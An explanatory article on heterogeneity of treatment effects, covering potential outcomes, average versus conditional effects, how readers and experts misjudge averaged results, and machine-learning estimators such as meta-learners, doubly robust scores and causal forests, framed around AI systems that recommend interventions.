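# Reporting how treatment effects differ between people when AI systems recommend interventions

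## What a treatment effect is and what an average leaves out

A treatment effect is the difference an intervention makes to an outcome, such as how much lower a patient's blood pressure is with a drug than it would have been without it, or how much more a worker earns after a training programme than the same worker would have earned otherwise. Statisticians use the word "treatment" for any such intervention, including a policy. Effects usually differ from person to person, which is called heterogeneity of treatment effects. This variation matters whenever someone uses research on many people to advise one person. Doctors have long done this, and AI systems, from clinical prediction tools to general chatbots, now do it too when they recommend drugs, programmes or policies. The evidence behind such advice is mostly a single number, the average effect in a study, which can be favourable even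 when some people gain nothing and others are harmed.

### Potential outcomes and the averages built from them

The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced the usual definition of an effect for randomised experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended it to observational data in 1974. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, explain it with a job-training programme. Each person has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is their employment outcome if they take part, and Y(0) is their employment outcome if they do not. The individual effect is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because each person either takes part or does not, so only one of the two outcomes occurs. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A larger study does not solve it, because one outcome is still missing for every person added.

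Studies therefore estimate averages of individual effects. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean over a whole population, E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is the mean among people who share certain measured characteristics x, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) treats these as versions of one formula, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | V], in which the analyst chooses the information V. The formula gives the ATE when V contains no information, a group's average effect when V is membership of that group, and the CATE when V includes every measured characteristic. Adding information preserves more of the differences between people but makes the quantity harder to estimate.

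Even the most detailed CATE is still an average. Two patients with the same age, diagnosis and test results have the same CATE but may respond in opposite ways. This limit also applies to AI models built specifically to estimate effects. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) defines the CATE as the effect to expect for a random individual with the given characteristics. Averaging the CATEs over the population gives the ATE, but the ATE alone is not enough to work out the CATEs.

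All of these estimates depend on conditions.

- **Comparability:** random assignment makes the people who get the treatment comparable with those who do not, and without it the analyst must assume that no unmeasured factor influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare.
- **Overlap:** every kind of person in the analysis must have some chance of getting the treatment and some chance of going without.
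- **No interference:** one person's treatment must not change another person's outcome, a condition that often fails for vaccines, because a vaccinated neighbour is less likely to pass on the disease.
- **Consistency:** the treatment must be well defined, so that the outcome on record is the potential outcome under the treatment the person actually had.

Bi and colleagues point out that overlap can be adequate in a study as a whole but fail inside a subgroup, for instance when nearly all the oldest patients got the drug.

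The statistician Stef van Buuren's online textbook gives an example of a misleading comparison in the section *Need for individual causal effects*. Patients who have surgery live 11 years on average and the others 5.4, so surgery appears to add 5.6 years. But operating on everyone would shorten lives by two years on average, and the best policy is to operate on only some patients. The comparison can mislead in this way when surgery is given mainly to the patients who benefit from it.

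### An invented drug

Suppose now that all the conditions hold. Before treatment, doctors can sort 1,000 patients with some illness into group A, with 750 people, and group B, with 250. Without the drug, 50% of each group recover. With it, 70% of group A and 30% of group B recover.

| Policy | Recoveries in group A | Recoveries in group B | Total out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 375 | 125 | 500 (50%) |
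| Treat everybody | 525 | 75 | 600 (60%) |
| Treat only group A | 525 | 125 | 650 (65%) |

The effect is +20 percentage points in group A and −20 in group B. Weighting these effects by group size gives an average treatment effect (ATE) of 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 20 = +10 points. A good trial would correctly report +10 points, although neither group has that effect. An advisor who knew only the average would recommend the drug to everyone. More people would recover overall than if no one took it, but 50 fewer would recover in group B.

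One recommendation for everyone does so badly here because the effect changes sign between groups. If the drug instead raised recovery in group B by 2 points, treating everyone would still produce the most recoveries, but few patients would accept months of nausea for so small a gain. As Bi and colleagues note, differences in size alone can change the best advice once the decision takes into account side effects, burden or a minimum worthwhile benefit.

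The group figures also don't determine how the drug affects individuals. The 150 extra recoveries in group A are a net figure, so the drug may help exactly 150 people there, or help more and harm some. The data can only place bounds on the number harmed.

### Eight ways to reach the same average

Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy (2023), in *Causal quartets*, drew two sets of four graphs to make this point. Every graph plots individual effects, and in every one the average is 0.1. The first set shows variation that nothing in the data would predict:

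- everyone has an effect of exactly 0.1;
- effects range between 0 and 0.2, so that everyone gains something;
- effects range widely, and some people lose while others gain;
- most people have no effect at all and a few have a large one.

In the second set, the effect depends on a characteristic known before treatment. It may rise steadily with that characteristic, which is what researchers usually assume when they look for variation. It may be zero up to a threshold and then climb, as with a training programme that doesn't help people who arrive without some minimum preparation. It may also climb and then level off. The last graph has a "sweet spot" in the middle. For example, a medical treatment may do nothing for the healthiest patients, who do not need it, or for the sickest, for whom it comes too late.

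These graphs were modeled on Anscombe's quartet, four scatterplots that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. The four have the same correlation but very different shapes, which anyone can see by plotting the data. Individual effects can't be checked this way, and Gelman and colleagues suspect that this is why researchers so easily assume a constant effect or don't think about variation at all.

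In their medical example, a doctor was planning a 126-patient trial of an existing drug for high-risk coronavirus patients. The doctor expected the drug to raise survival by 25 percentage points and thought this was a conservative guess. Suppose that 30% survive without the drug and 55% with it. This average rise of 25 points need not mean that every patient's chances rise by 25 points. Of every 1,000 patients, perhaps 300 live either way, 450 die either way, and the drug saves 250. Or perhaps the drug saves 350 and kills 100, while 200 live either way and 350 die either way. In both cases, a trial would record 30% survival without the drug and 55% with it, however many patients it enrolled.

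If a drug works in some patients and not in others, its average effect depends on which patients are in the study. The invented drug's ATE is +10 points when three-quarters of patients belong to group A. It would be zero in a hospital with equal numbers from each group, and −10 where three-quarters belong to group B, even though the drug's effect within each group stays the same. Trials often recruit the people most likely to benefit, because a larger effect is easier to detect. Gelman and colleagues see nothing wrong with that, but the resulting average will tend to be too high for the wider population. Deaton and Cartwright argue more generally, in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, that a trial's estimate applies to its own sample, and that extending it to anyone else needs a justification.

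Considering how effects vary between people also helps check whether an average is believable. One randomised evaluation of an early-childhood programme estimated that the programme raised adult earnings by 42%. If many of the children gained almost nothing, as seems likely over twenty years, others must have gained 100% or more. Gelman and colleagues conclude that the estimate is probably far too high.

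### Three kinds of spread

The imprecision of an estimated mean, the spread of outcomes, and the spread of effects are three separate quantities. Published results usually include some measure of uncertainty, which readers can easily mistake for a measure of how much effects differ between people.

*How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) uses an imaginary game to separate imprecision in a mean from the spread of outcomes. Players slide boulders across ice. A standard boulder travels 100 metres on average and a special one 104, and both have a standard deviation, the usual measure of how far single results lie from their mean, of 15.3 metres. The standard error measures the imprecision of each mean. It equals σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation and n the number of slides, so it falls from about 0.48 metres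 with 1,000 slides to about 0.05 with 100,000. With either number of slides, 95% of those with a standard boulder cover between about 70 and 130 metres. Even experts confuse imprecision with the spread of outcomes, according to *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* by Zhang, Heck and colleagues.

Neither quantity measures the spread of effects. The distances in the game would look the same if the special boulder added 4 metres to every slide, or if it lengthened many slides and shortened others. *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?* gives the example of a real trial with the same ambiguity. The trial randomly assigned 340 patients to a breathing device that delivers continuous airway pressure or to a sham version, and measured their blood pressure over 24 hours. Pressure fell by 2.1 mmHg more with the real device, with a 95% confidence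 interval from 0.4 to 3.7, which shows how imprecise the estimate of the mean is. Patients' blood pressures varied far more, with standard deviations of 11 and 12 mmHg at the start. These results are still consistent with the device lowering everyone's pressure by the same 2.1 mmHg.

There is a partial test. A constant effect shifts every outcome by the same amount, so outcomes should vary equally in the treated and untreated groups, as *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* explains. Greater variation among treated patients would hint that the effect differs between them. The hint is weak in both directions. The variances of the potential outcomes obey

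Var[Y(1)] = Var[Y(0)] + Var[effect] + 2 Cov[Y(0), effect],

where the last term, a covariance, is negative if the people who would do worst untreated gain the most. It can then cancel the variance of the effect exactly, and equal spread in the two groups would hide real differences. In the other direction, *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* lists ordinary reasons for extra variation in the treated group, such as uneven dropout and properties of the measurement, and accepts such variation only as screening evidence.

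The opposite mistake is to assume that effects differ wherever outcomes differ. Senn (2018), in *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine*, objects to sorting trial participants into "responders" and "non-responders", because a patient who improves on a drug might have improved anyway. In a trial that gave 71 patients two doses of the same drug, 20 responded to both doses, 29 to neither and 14 only to the higher dose. The remaining eight responded only to the lower dose, which is hard to explain if response is a fixed trait. Senn's explanation is that a patient's response varies from one occasion to the next.

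In Senn's headache example, 50% of people on placebo and 60% of those on paracetamol are free of pain two hours after treatment. These figures would arise if paracetamol worked for everyone on 60% of occasions, or if it worked on every occasion for 60% of people. One such trial cannot distinguish these possibilities, and looking for the people who respond would be worthwhile only in the second case. For recurring conditions, researchers can learn more from N-of-1 trials, in which the same person receives each treatment several times. Even these do not reveal an individual effect directly, since the order of treatments can influence the result, and they are no use for drugs taken once or for fatal illnesses.

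### Relative and absolute effects

Whether an effect is "the same for everyone" also depends on the scale. Medical results often appear as relative reductions ("cuts the risk by a quarter"), but a patient deciding on treatment needs to know the absolute change in risk. In *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials*, Kent, Rothwell and colleagues (2010) considered a hypothetical treatment that lowers every patient's risk of a bad outcome by 25%. The treatment also causes a small harm of two serious adverse events per 1,000 patients per year, or one percentage point over five years.

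| Patients | Risk untreated | Risk treated, no added harm | Risk treated, with added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical risk (75% of patients) | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| High risk (25% of patients) | 20% | 15% | 16% |
| All | 8% | 6% | 7% |

Without the harm, the same relative reduction lowers risk by 1 percentage point for a typical patient and 5 points for a high-risk one. Preventing one bad outcome therefore requires treating 100 typical patients or 20 high-risk ones, while the overall figure is 50. With the harm included, three-quarters of patients get no net benefit, although the trial as a whole still shows one. If the two groups' risks without treatment were further apart, at 2% and 30%, treatment would raise the typical patient's risk from 2% to 2.5% but still lower the overall risk from 9% to 7.75%.

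Kent and colleagues report that in large trials, the quarter of patients at highest baseline risk often have 5 to 20 times the event rate of the quarter at lowest risk. They cite drotrecogin alfa, a drug for severe sepsis that reduced deaths overall in its main trial. The reduction occurred only in the half of patients with a high risk of dying, while the rest faced a risk of bleeding with no gain in survival.

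The growth of absolute benefit with baseline risk is called risk magnification. Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, reviewed analyses of randomised trials that had grouped patients by predicted risk. In 23 of these analyses, the researchers claimed that effects varied, and in 13 of the 23 the effects varied only on the absolute scale. An advisor could therefore be correct in describing a relative effect as uniform even when the absolute benefit to the person asking is several times larger or smaller than the average.

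### Why studies report averages anyway

The preference for averages is nearly as old as the theory. Neyman knew that individual effects could vary, but by 1935, according to van Buuren's *Problem of causal inference*, Neyman seems to have decided that the variation was of little interest so long as average crop yields were equal. Classical methods went further and assumed that a treatment has the same effect on every unit.

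Researchers have good reasons, beyond habit, to report an average effect. In a randomised experiment, the difference between the two groups' mean outcomes is an unbiased estimate of the average effect, though Deaton and Cartwright caution that an unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. No comparably simple calculation yields the individual effects. Differences between subgroups are much harder to estimate and need far larger samples, so Gelman and colleagues accept that it can make sense to fit a model with a constant effect even when the analyst doubts that the effect is constant. If the effect is constant, or close to it, the average applies to every patient.

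Senn points out that for noisy measurements such as pain scores and cholesterol, the mean of all participants can give a more accurate prediction for an individual than a single reading from that person. Senn also sees no reason to assume that a drug with a small average benefit must work spectacularly in some hidden subgroup, since the drug may simply be weak.

Finally, some decisions have to be the same for everybody. If a health service cannot tell group A from group B, it can only offer the invented drug to all 1,000 patients or to none. The ATE of 10 points is the relevant figure for that choice, because it means that offering the drug leads to 100 more recoveries.

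## How readers misread average effects

Published averages usually come with error bars, which may show either the imprecision of the mean (the standard error) or the spread of individual outcomes (the standard deviation). Hofman and colleagues cite a review of the journal *Nature Methods* in 2012, in which 49% of error bars showed a standard error, 42% showed a standard deviation and 5% were unexplained. In a study of 1,000 people, a standard deviation bar is about 32 times as long as a standard error bar.

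Several experiments have tested what people conclude from summaries of average effects. Readers, including experts, often expect a treatment to make a difference more reliably than it does. Much less is known about whether they realise that the effect itself can differ from person to person.

### A game with a correct answer

Hofman and colleagues based their first experiment on the boulder game described earlier. They recruited 2,400 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and removed 49 who had already taken part in a pilot. Each participant imagined competing against an equally skilled opponent for a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars", which went to the player with the longer slide. Before the match, they could rent the special boulder, which slides 104 metres on average instead of 100. This advantage is about a quarter of a standard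 deviation, a typical effect size in psychology and medicine. It raises the chance of winning from 50% to 57%, so a player who wanted to maximise average winnings should pay no more than 250 × (0.57 − 0.50) = 17.5 Ice Dollars.

Everyone saw a graph of the same two means but was randomly assigned to see one of two kinds of error bars. Some saw 95% confidence intervals, which extended about one metre either side of each mean. Others saw 95% prediction intervals, which cover 95% of individual slides and extended about 30 metres either side. Participants then gave the most they would pay for the special boulder and estimated their chance of winning with it. The analysis covered the 1,743 people who correctly put their chance of winning with the standard boulder at 50%.

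A second experiment, with 1,830 people after the same check, added two displays. One kept the confidence intervals but stretched the axis to cover the range of individual slides. The other was an animation in which each frame showed one random slide of each boulder, so viewers could see how often the special boulder won. The table gives the average answers for the 4-metre advantage, with prices in Ice Dollars.

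| Display | Price, first experiment | Estimated chance of winning, first experiment | Price, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals | 80 | 86% | 88 |
| Confidence intervals, stretched axis | – | – | 70 |
| Prediction intervals | 50 | 67% | 52 |
| Animated slides | – | – | 49 |
| Correct answer | 17.5 | 57% | 17.5 |

In these conditions, the caption described only the interval in the graph. Other participants in the first experiment read a caption that gave both intervals. This narrowed the gap, but they still offered 72 Ice Dollars if the graph showed confidence intervals and 54 if it showed prediction intervals.

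In the second experiment, participants also placed 100 balls along a scale of distances to show where they thought 100 slides would land. Their means were about right, but people who had seen confidence intervals bunched the balls too closely, with a standard deviation of about 11 metres instead of the true 15.3. People who had seen prediction intervals or the animation spread the balls slightly too widely, with a standard deviation of about 17.5 metres.

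Half the participants in the second experiment saw a much better boulder, which averaged 116 metres, won 76% of the time and was worth 65 Ice Dollars. People who saw prediction intervals or the animation priced it about right, but their estimates of its chance of winning were only 10 percentage points higher than other participants' estimates for the weaker boulder. The true difference was 19 points. Among people who saw confidence intervals, the estimates differed by only 3 points, partly because many people put the weaker boulder's chance close to 100%.

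Even people who saw prediction intervals offered about three times the correct price for the weaker boulder, so confidence intervals explain only part of the error. The answer slider started at 250, which may have raised offers in every group, but this can't explain the differences between groups.

### Experts

Hofman and colleagues tested only laypeople, but they suspected that scientists would make similar mistakes. They cite some support for this from an earlier study, in which researchers and graduate students endorsed, on average, more than half of the false statements they were shown about confidence intervals.

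Zhang and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with medical professionals, professional data scientists and tenure-track faculty. Participants saw the same scientific findings along with how imprecisely the means were estimated, how much individual outcomes varied, or both. Those who saw only the imprecision of the means could greatly overestimate the effects. Showing both made participants' answers more accurate and, on average, did not change their other impressions of the findings.

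The data scientists and faculty judged a result adapted from a study of violent video games. In the original study, people who had played a violent game gave an opponent longer blasts of noise, on average, than people who had played a non-violent one. Eckles (2023), in *Confusions about inference prediction and probability of superiority*, quotes means of 6.81 and 6.65 on a logarithmic scale, and the standard deviation within groups works out at about 0.52. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random player of the violent game would score higher than a random player of the other game only about 59% of the time. Eckles also questions whether the study established any difference, because its evidence was statistically weak and it found no significant effect on the loudness of the blasts.

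Most of the 542 clinicians surveyed in *Clinician Conceptualization of the Benefits of Treatments for Individual Patients* (Morgan and Pineles, 2021) also significantly overestimated the benefits of therapies for common diseases. Those who gave higher estimates were more likely to treat similar patients in their own practice. The survey did not test how the presentation of results affects estimates, so the overestimates may have had little to do with error bars.

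### The chance of winning and the chance of benefiting

The 57% in the boulder game is a probability of superiority, the chance that a randomly chosen treated outcome is better than a randomly chosen untreated one. In their hypotheses, Hofman and colleagues described it as the probability that the treatment "provides a benefit over a control condition". Eckles points out that these are different quantities. If the special boulder adds exactly 4 metres to every slide, all players benefit, yet they win only 57% of their matches. If slides varied more, the chance of winning would fall towards 50% even though everyone still benefited.

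The two quantities can even lead to different decisions, as in an example Eckles takes from a 1992 paper by the statistician David Hand. In this example, higher numbers are better.

| Person | Outcome untreated | Outcome treated | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Third | 3 | 4 | +1 |

The treatment helps two of the three people, but its average effect is −1 because the first person loses more than the other two gain together. If we compare each person's treated outcome with all three people's untreated outcomes, the treated outcome is higher in only three of the nine pairs. This makes the probability of superiority one in three, which seems to count against the treatment even though it helps most people.

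The game differs from real treatments in a way that affects how far its results apply to them. A player benefits from a longer slide only if it beats the opponent's, so the value of the special boulder depends on how much slides vary. A patient who takes a drug for high blood pressure is not competing with anyone. If the drug lowers everyone's pressure by 4 mmHg, that patient gains the same amount however much other patients' pressures vary.

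Eckles doubts that people choosing a treatment usually need to consider this kind of variation. Jessica Hullman, a co-author of the boulder study, replied that she had also become more sceptical of such measures, because how much variation matters depends on the decision. Zhang and colleagues still used the probability of superiority but dropped the incorrect description. Participants in the game misjudged their chances, but they would not necessarily overpay for a drug to the same degree.

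### How policymakers learn from new studies

People usually have some expectation about a treatment before they read a study of it. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, compared the way people revise these expectations with the standard rule from Bayesian statistics:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate), where k = v² / (v² + s²).

Here v² is the variance of the reader's old belief and s² is the variance of the study's estimate, so a more precise study gets more weight. Suppose an official believes that a programme raises school enrolment by 2 percentage points, with a variance of 1, and a study then finds an effect of 5 points. If the study's variance is also 1, k is 0.5 and the official's estimate should rise to 3.5 points. If the study's variance is 4, k is 0.2 and the estimate should rise to 2.6 points.

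Vivalt and Coville looked for two biases. One was asymmetric optimism, responding more to good news than to equally surprising bad news. They modelled people with this bias as seeing each result as slightly better than it is. The other was variance neglect, paying too little attention to how precise a study is. An official with this second bias might move their estimate to about 3 points after either of the two studies above.

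The experiment's 400 participants were government officials, staff of development banks and aid agencies, and researchers. Of these, 180 were interviewed at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, and the rest by video call or at the banks' headquarters. Participants considered two programmes meant to raise school enrolment, one that paid families and one that provided school meals. They assigned probabilities to the possible effects of each, saw two hypothetical study results and then revised their probabilities. The results were on average half a point better or worse than the participant's first guess. Some participants also saw confidence intervals extending 2 or 3 points either side of the results.

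Participants gave significantly more weight to good news in four of the six main analyses. The evidence of variance neglect was weaker, and only one of three tests was significant. The answers were also noisy. Someone who moves part of the way from an old belief towards new evidence has a k between 0 and 1, but only 55% of values fell in that range. Officials started with higher and more confident expectations than researchers, although they reported knowing less about the programmes. The groups did not differ significantly in either bias.

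Vivalt and Coville then simulated a reader with the typical biases who sees six new studies. This reader would expect an effect of 4.5 percentage points, nearly 10% more than the 4.1 that an unbiased Bayesian with the same starting beliefs would expect. The biased reader's 95% interval for the effect would also be 31% narrower, at 2.2 points instead of 3.2. Vivalt and Coville warn against relying too much on these numbers, because they depend on the assumed starting beliefs and studies.

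The 31% figure also reflects overconfidence more than variance neglect as the paper defines it. The simulation represents the bias by subtracting the same amount from every study's variance. A reader who did this would trust all studies too much but would still distinguish precise studies from imprecise ones.

Another part of the experiment suggests that people do notice large differences in precision. Participants divided funding between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. This time the intervals for cash transfers extended either 2 or 5 points on each side of the estimate. People who saw the wider intervals gave 8.4 percentage points less of the money to cash transfers and 5.7 points more to research.

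Sample sizes may be easier to use than confidence intervals. In a follow-up, 877 Mechanical Turk workers bid tokens for study results that would help them guess a programme's effect. An ideal Bayesian with their starting beliefs would have bid about 40 tokens for the most precise result and 5 for the least precise. The workers bid 22 and 17 when shown 95% confidence intervals, and 26 and 15 when shown the equivalent sample sizes, closer to the ideal but still far from it. They also bid more for a result with a 99% interval than for the same result with a 95% interval, so many probably did not understand what the intervals meant. Vivalt and Coville did not repeat this test with policymakers.

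### Do readers think about variation in the effect?

None of these experiments asked readers how much a treatment's effect differs between people. Hofman and colleagues asked how far the boulders would slide, but not whether the special boulder would help every slide equally. Vivalt and Coville deliberately avoided the question by describing the hypothetical studies as replications. Otherwise, participants might have had different theories of why results varied, and the researchers could not have worked out the correct response.

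In the interviews, participants explained their answers in their own words, and very few mentioned that a programme might work differently in different places. This is only weak evidence that they would overlook such differences elsewhere, because describing the studies as replications gave participants little reason to mention them.

The survey of clinicians comes closer, since it concerned an individual patient's chance of benefiting. But trials show only a treatment's net effect, as the invented drug illustrated. Comparing clinicians' answers with that net effect does not test whether they realise that a treatment may help some patients and harm others.

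In *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026) asked researchers directly how effects vary between people, though they interviewed only three, all of whom were planning studies. Each researcher first estimated the average effect if the treatment worked as intended. They then described the people likely to have the largest and smallest effects and estimated how many would fall in between. The interviewers used these answers to calculate a second average.

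All three researchers liked the exercise. They found it easy to describe the people at the extremes but had trouble saying who would be near the average. One thought the second average was implausible and that he might have overestimated how many people would have the largest effect.

Gelman and colleagues propose a rough correction for anyone who starts from the effect of a treatment that works as intended. In practice, effects might range from zero up to that figure and average half of it. If half of the participants also get no effect, for instance because they never take the pills, the average falls to a quarter of the original figure.

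Three interviews can't show how common such mistakes are, and predicting a study's result is different from interpreting a reported one. Researchers could test interpretation directly by telling readers that the invented drug raises recovery by 10 percentage points on average, then asking how many of 1,000 patients would be worse off with it. The correct answer is that the number can't be determined from the average alone.

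### When the average is enough

Ignoring variation is not always a mistake. Consider a planner who must treat everyone alike and wants the greatest total benefit. Treating all N people instead of none changes the total outcome by

Σ[Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)] = N × ATE.

The planner doesn't need to know how the effect varies between people, because the invented drug's 100 extra recoveries would count the same if the effect were +10 points in both groups.

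The same reasoning applies to a patient who cannot find out whether they are in group A or group B. For this patient, the chance of recovery is 50% without the drug and 60% with it. If they care only about recovery, they should take the drug, and learning that its effect varies would not change the decision. More generally, someone who judges a treatment only by its likely outcomes needs to know how outcomes are distributed with and without it. Researchers can estimate both distributions from a trial without knowing the treatment's effect on any individual.

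Any decision for a whole group also has to weigh gains against losses. Eckles quotes the statistician Thomas Lumley, who argues that when a treatment makes some people better and others worse, and nobody can predict which, the choice must depend on the size of the gains and losses as well as the number of people in each group. In Hand's example, a majority vote would favour the treatment even though one person loses 5 points and the other two gain only 1 each. Lumley adds that ranking all possible results consistently requires reducing each set of outcomes to a single number. The mean is the natural choice if a unit of benefit counts equally whoever receives it.

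Too much attention to individual cases can also mislead readers. People with an *outcome orientation* predict each outcome from a story about its causes and neglect how often similar events occur. A doctor who remembers one patient's dramatic recovery and disregards a large trial would make this mistake.

Officials do not add up benefits as consistently as the ideal planner. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked senior employees from 22 US government agencies for the most they would spend on hypothetical programmes. The programmes differed in how many people they reached, how long their effects lasted and whether they changed the outcome that ultimately mattered. Doubling a programme's total impact raised officials' valuations by only about 26%, and those of the general public by about 16%. Valuations proportional to impact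 would have risen by 100%.

Part of the problem was probably that the calculation was difficult, because officials' valuations tracked impact more closely when they saw two programmes side by side or had a calculator that showed the annual cost per person. Some officials may also have had other reasons to value a programme, such as the career benefits of launching something new.

The case for using the average depends on the planner having no choice but to treat everyone alike. If the planner can tell group A from group B, treating only group A produces 50 more recoveries than treating everyone, which the average does not show. A doctor or an AI advisor is in the same position if a simple question would reveal the patient's group.

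It also depends on counting gains and losses equally. Many people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help someone else by the same amount. Going by group totals, the invented drug adds 150 recoveries in group A and prevents 50 in group B. Anyone who considers a lost recovery more than three times as bad as an extra recovery is good would rather treat nobody than everyone, despite the positive average. Income raises a similar problem, because an extra $1,000 usually matters more to a poor family than to a rich one. A planner who agrees could still use an average, but would have to average well-being rather than dollars.

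Finally, the planner needs the average effect among the people the policy will reach, and the invented drug's average effect depends on the mix of groups. To predict the new average from the original trial, the planner would need to know the effect in each group. So even someone who cares only about the total effect and must treat everyone alike may need to know how effects vary before applying a result to a new population.

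## Estimating effects for subgroups with machine learning

In the invented example, doctors already know whether each patient belongs to group A or B. Real datasets may describe each patient by dozens of characteristics, and researchers often don't know in advance which ones change the effect. Machine learning can search through the combinations. However, a model normally learns from examples with known answers, such as patients whose recovery is on record, and no record contains the treatment's effect on an individual patient. Researchers therefore use observed outcomes to estimate the CATE, the average effect among people with the same measured characteristics.

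### Meta-learners

A meta-learner is a recipe for turning any ordinary prediction method into an effect estimator. The online textbook chapter *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Machine Learning* sets out five. One of the simplest is the T-learner, where the T stands for "two":

1. Fit a model to the treated patients that predicts their outcome from their characteristics, μ₁(x).
2. Fit a second model to the untreated patients, μ₀(x).
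3. For a new patient, estimate the effect as μ₁(x) − μ₀(x).

With enough data on the invented drug, this gives 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 in group A and 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 in group B.

The T-learner gives wrong estimates when its two models make different errors. Suppose another drug raises everyone's chance of recovery by 10 percentage points, from 40% to 50% in younger patients and from 60% to 70% in older ones. If there are many untreated patients, the model trained on them will capture the difference between the age groups. If there are few treated patients, the model trained on them may predict 60% for everybody. Subtracting the first model's predictions from the second's then gives an estimated effect of 20 points for younger patients and zero for older ones, although the true effect is 10 points for both.

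The S-learner ("single") avoids this by fitting one model to everyone, with treatment as one of the inputs. If the effect is small, treatment may help so little in predicting the outcome that the model makes little use of it, which pulls the estimated effect towards zero. The X-learner is designed for treatment and control groups of very different sizes. It uses each group's model to fill in the other group's missing outcomes, then gives the most weight to comparisons that use the larger group's model.

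The R-learner takes a different approach. It starts with two predictions that ignore the effect: m(x), the expected outcome of a patient with characteristics x, whether treated or not, and e(x), the probability that such a patient gets the treatment. It then looks for the effect function τ(x) that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ [(Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ)) − (Dᵢ − e(Xᵢ)) × τ(Xᵢ)]²

Here Yᵢ is the patient's outcome, and Dᵢ is 1 for a treated patient and 0 for an untreated one. The first bracket is how much better the patient did than expected, and the second is how much more treatment the patient had than expected. If patients in a subgroup tend to do better than expected when treated and worse than expected when untreated, τ is positive for that subgroup.

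A patient whose treatment was almost certain has a D close to e, so they hardly influence the sum. This makes the R-learner fairly stable, but its estimates depend mainly on patients who could plausibly have been either treated or untreated.

### The doubly robust score

The fifth recipe, the DR-learner, gives each patient a doubly robust score and then fits a model that predicts the score from the patient's characteristics. The score is

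μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) + D(Y − μ₁(X))/e(X) − (1 − D)(Y − μ₀(X))/(1 − e(X)).

The first two terms are the T-learner's estimate. The other terms correct it using the patient's actual outcome. Dividing by the probability of treatment makes each treated patient stand in for similar untreated patients, and the last term does the reverse.

Take a group A patient in a trial that gave the drug to half of its participants, so e = 0.5. The models predict a 70% chance of recovery with the drug and 50% without it. If this patient took the drug and recovered, the score is

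0.7 − 0.5 + (1 − 0.7)/0.5 = 0.8.

The table shows the four possible scores for a patient in this group.

| Treatment and outcome | Score | Share of that arm |
|---|---|---|
| Drug, recovered | 0.8 | 70% |
| Drug, did not recover | −1.2 | 30% |
| No drug, recovered | −0.8 | 50% |
| No drug, did not recover | 1.2 | 50% |

None of these scores is the patient's individual effect, which for recovery can only be −1, 0 or 1. But they average 0.2 in each arm, the correct effect for group A.

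The score is called doubly robust because its average is correct if either the outcome models or the treatment probabilities are correct. Suppose the outcome models miss the difference between the groups and predict 60% recovery with the drug and 50% without it for everyone. In group B, where only 30% of treated patients recover, the scores then average −0.5 for treated patients and 0.1 for untreated patients. The average across the group is −0.2, which is the true effect. If the outcome models are right and the probabilities are wrong, the corrections average zero, so the average score is still correct. In a randomised trial the researchers set the probabilities, so one of the two conditions is already met.

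Analysts must also calculate each patient's score with models fitted to other patients, which is called cross-fitting. Otherwise a flexible model can partly memorise a patient's outcome, and the correction will be too small.

### Causal forests

A causal forest searches directly for differences in the treatment effect, using many causal trees that each divide patients into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) gives a hypothetical tree in which a treatment reduces adverse events by 3 percentage points among women over 65 but increases them by 2 points among men with systolic blood pressure below 140.

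An ordinary decision tree chooses questions that separate patients with good outcomes from patients with bad ones. A causal tree chooses questions that separate large effects from small ones. A common rule scores each possible split as

(n₁n₂/n²) × (τ̂₁ − τ̂₂)²,

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two new groups, n is their total and τ̂₁ and τ̂₂ are their estimated effects. Separating groups A and B scores 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.4² = 0.03. Separating 20 members of group B from everyone else scores only about 0.002, so the rule favours splits that involve many patients. The tree keeps splitting until the groups reach a minimum size.

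*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) uses a forest of 3,000 trees to study reminders to renew student financial aid. Each tree is built from a different random sample of the students. To estimate the effect for a student with characteristics x, the forest gives each student in the data a weight that depends on how often the trees put that student in the same group as a student with characteristics x. The estimate is the weighted average outcome of treated students minus that of untreated students.

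A tree that tries thousands of splits will find some that look important only by chance. Estimating the effects from the same patients will then exaggerate the differences between subgroups. An "honest" tree therefore uses one part of its sample to choose the splits and another to estimate the effects, which leaves fewer patients for each task.

### When the estimates fail

All of these methods need overlap between treated and untreated patients. Suppose doctors outside a trial give the invented drug to only 2% of some kind of group A patient. The doubly robust score of a treated patient is then 15.2 after a recovery and −34.8 otherwise, so a handful of people can determine the estimate. Analysts often reduce this problem by capping the treatment probabilities, for example at 2% and 98%. Capping makes the estimate less variable, but the score then no longer fully corrects errors in the outcome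 models. A T-learner's problem is harder to notice, because it produces an ordinary-looking estimate even where there are no treated patients to learn from.

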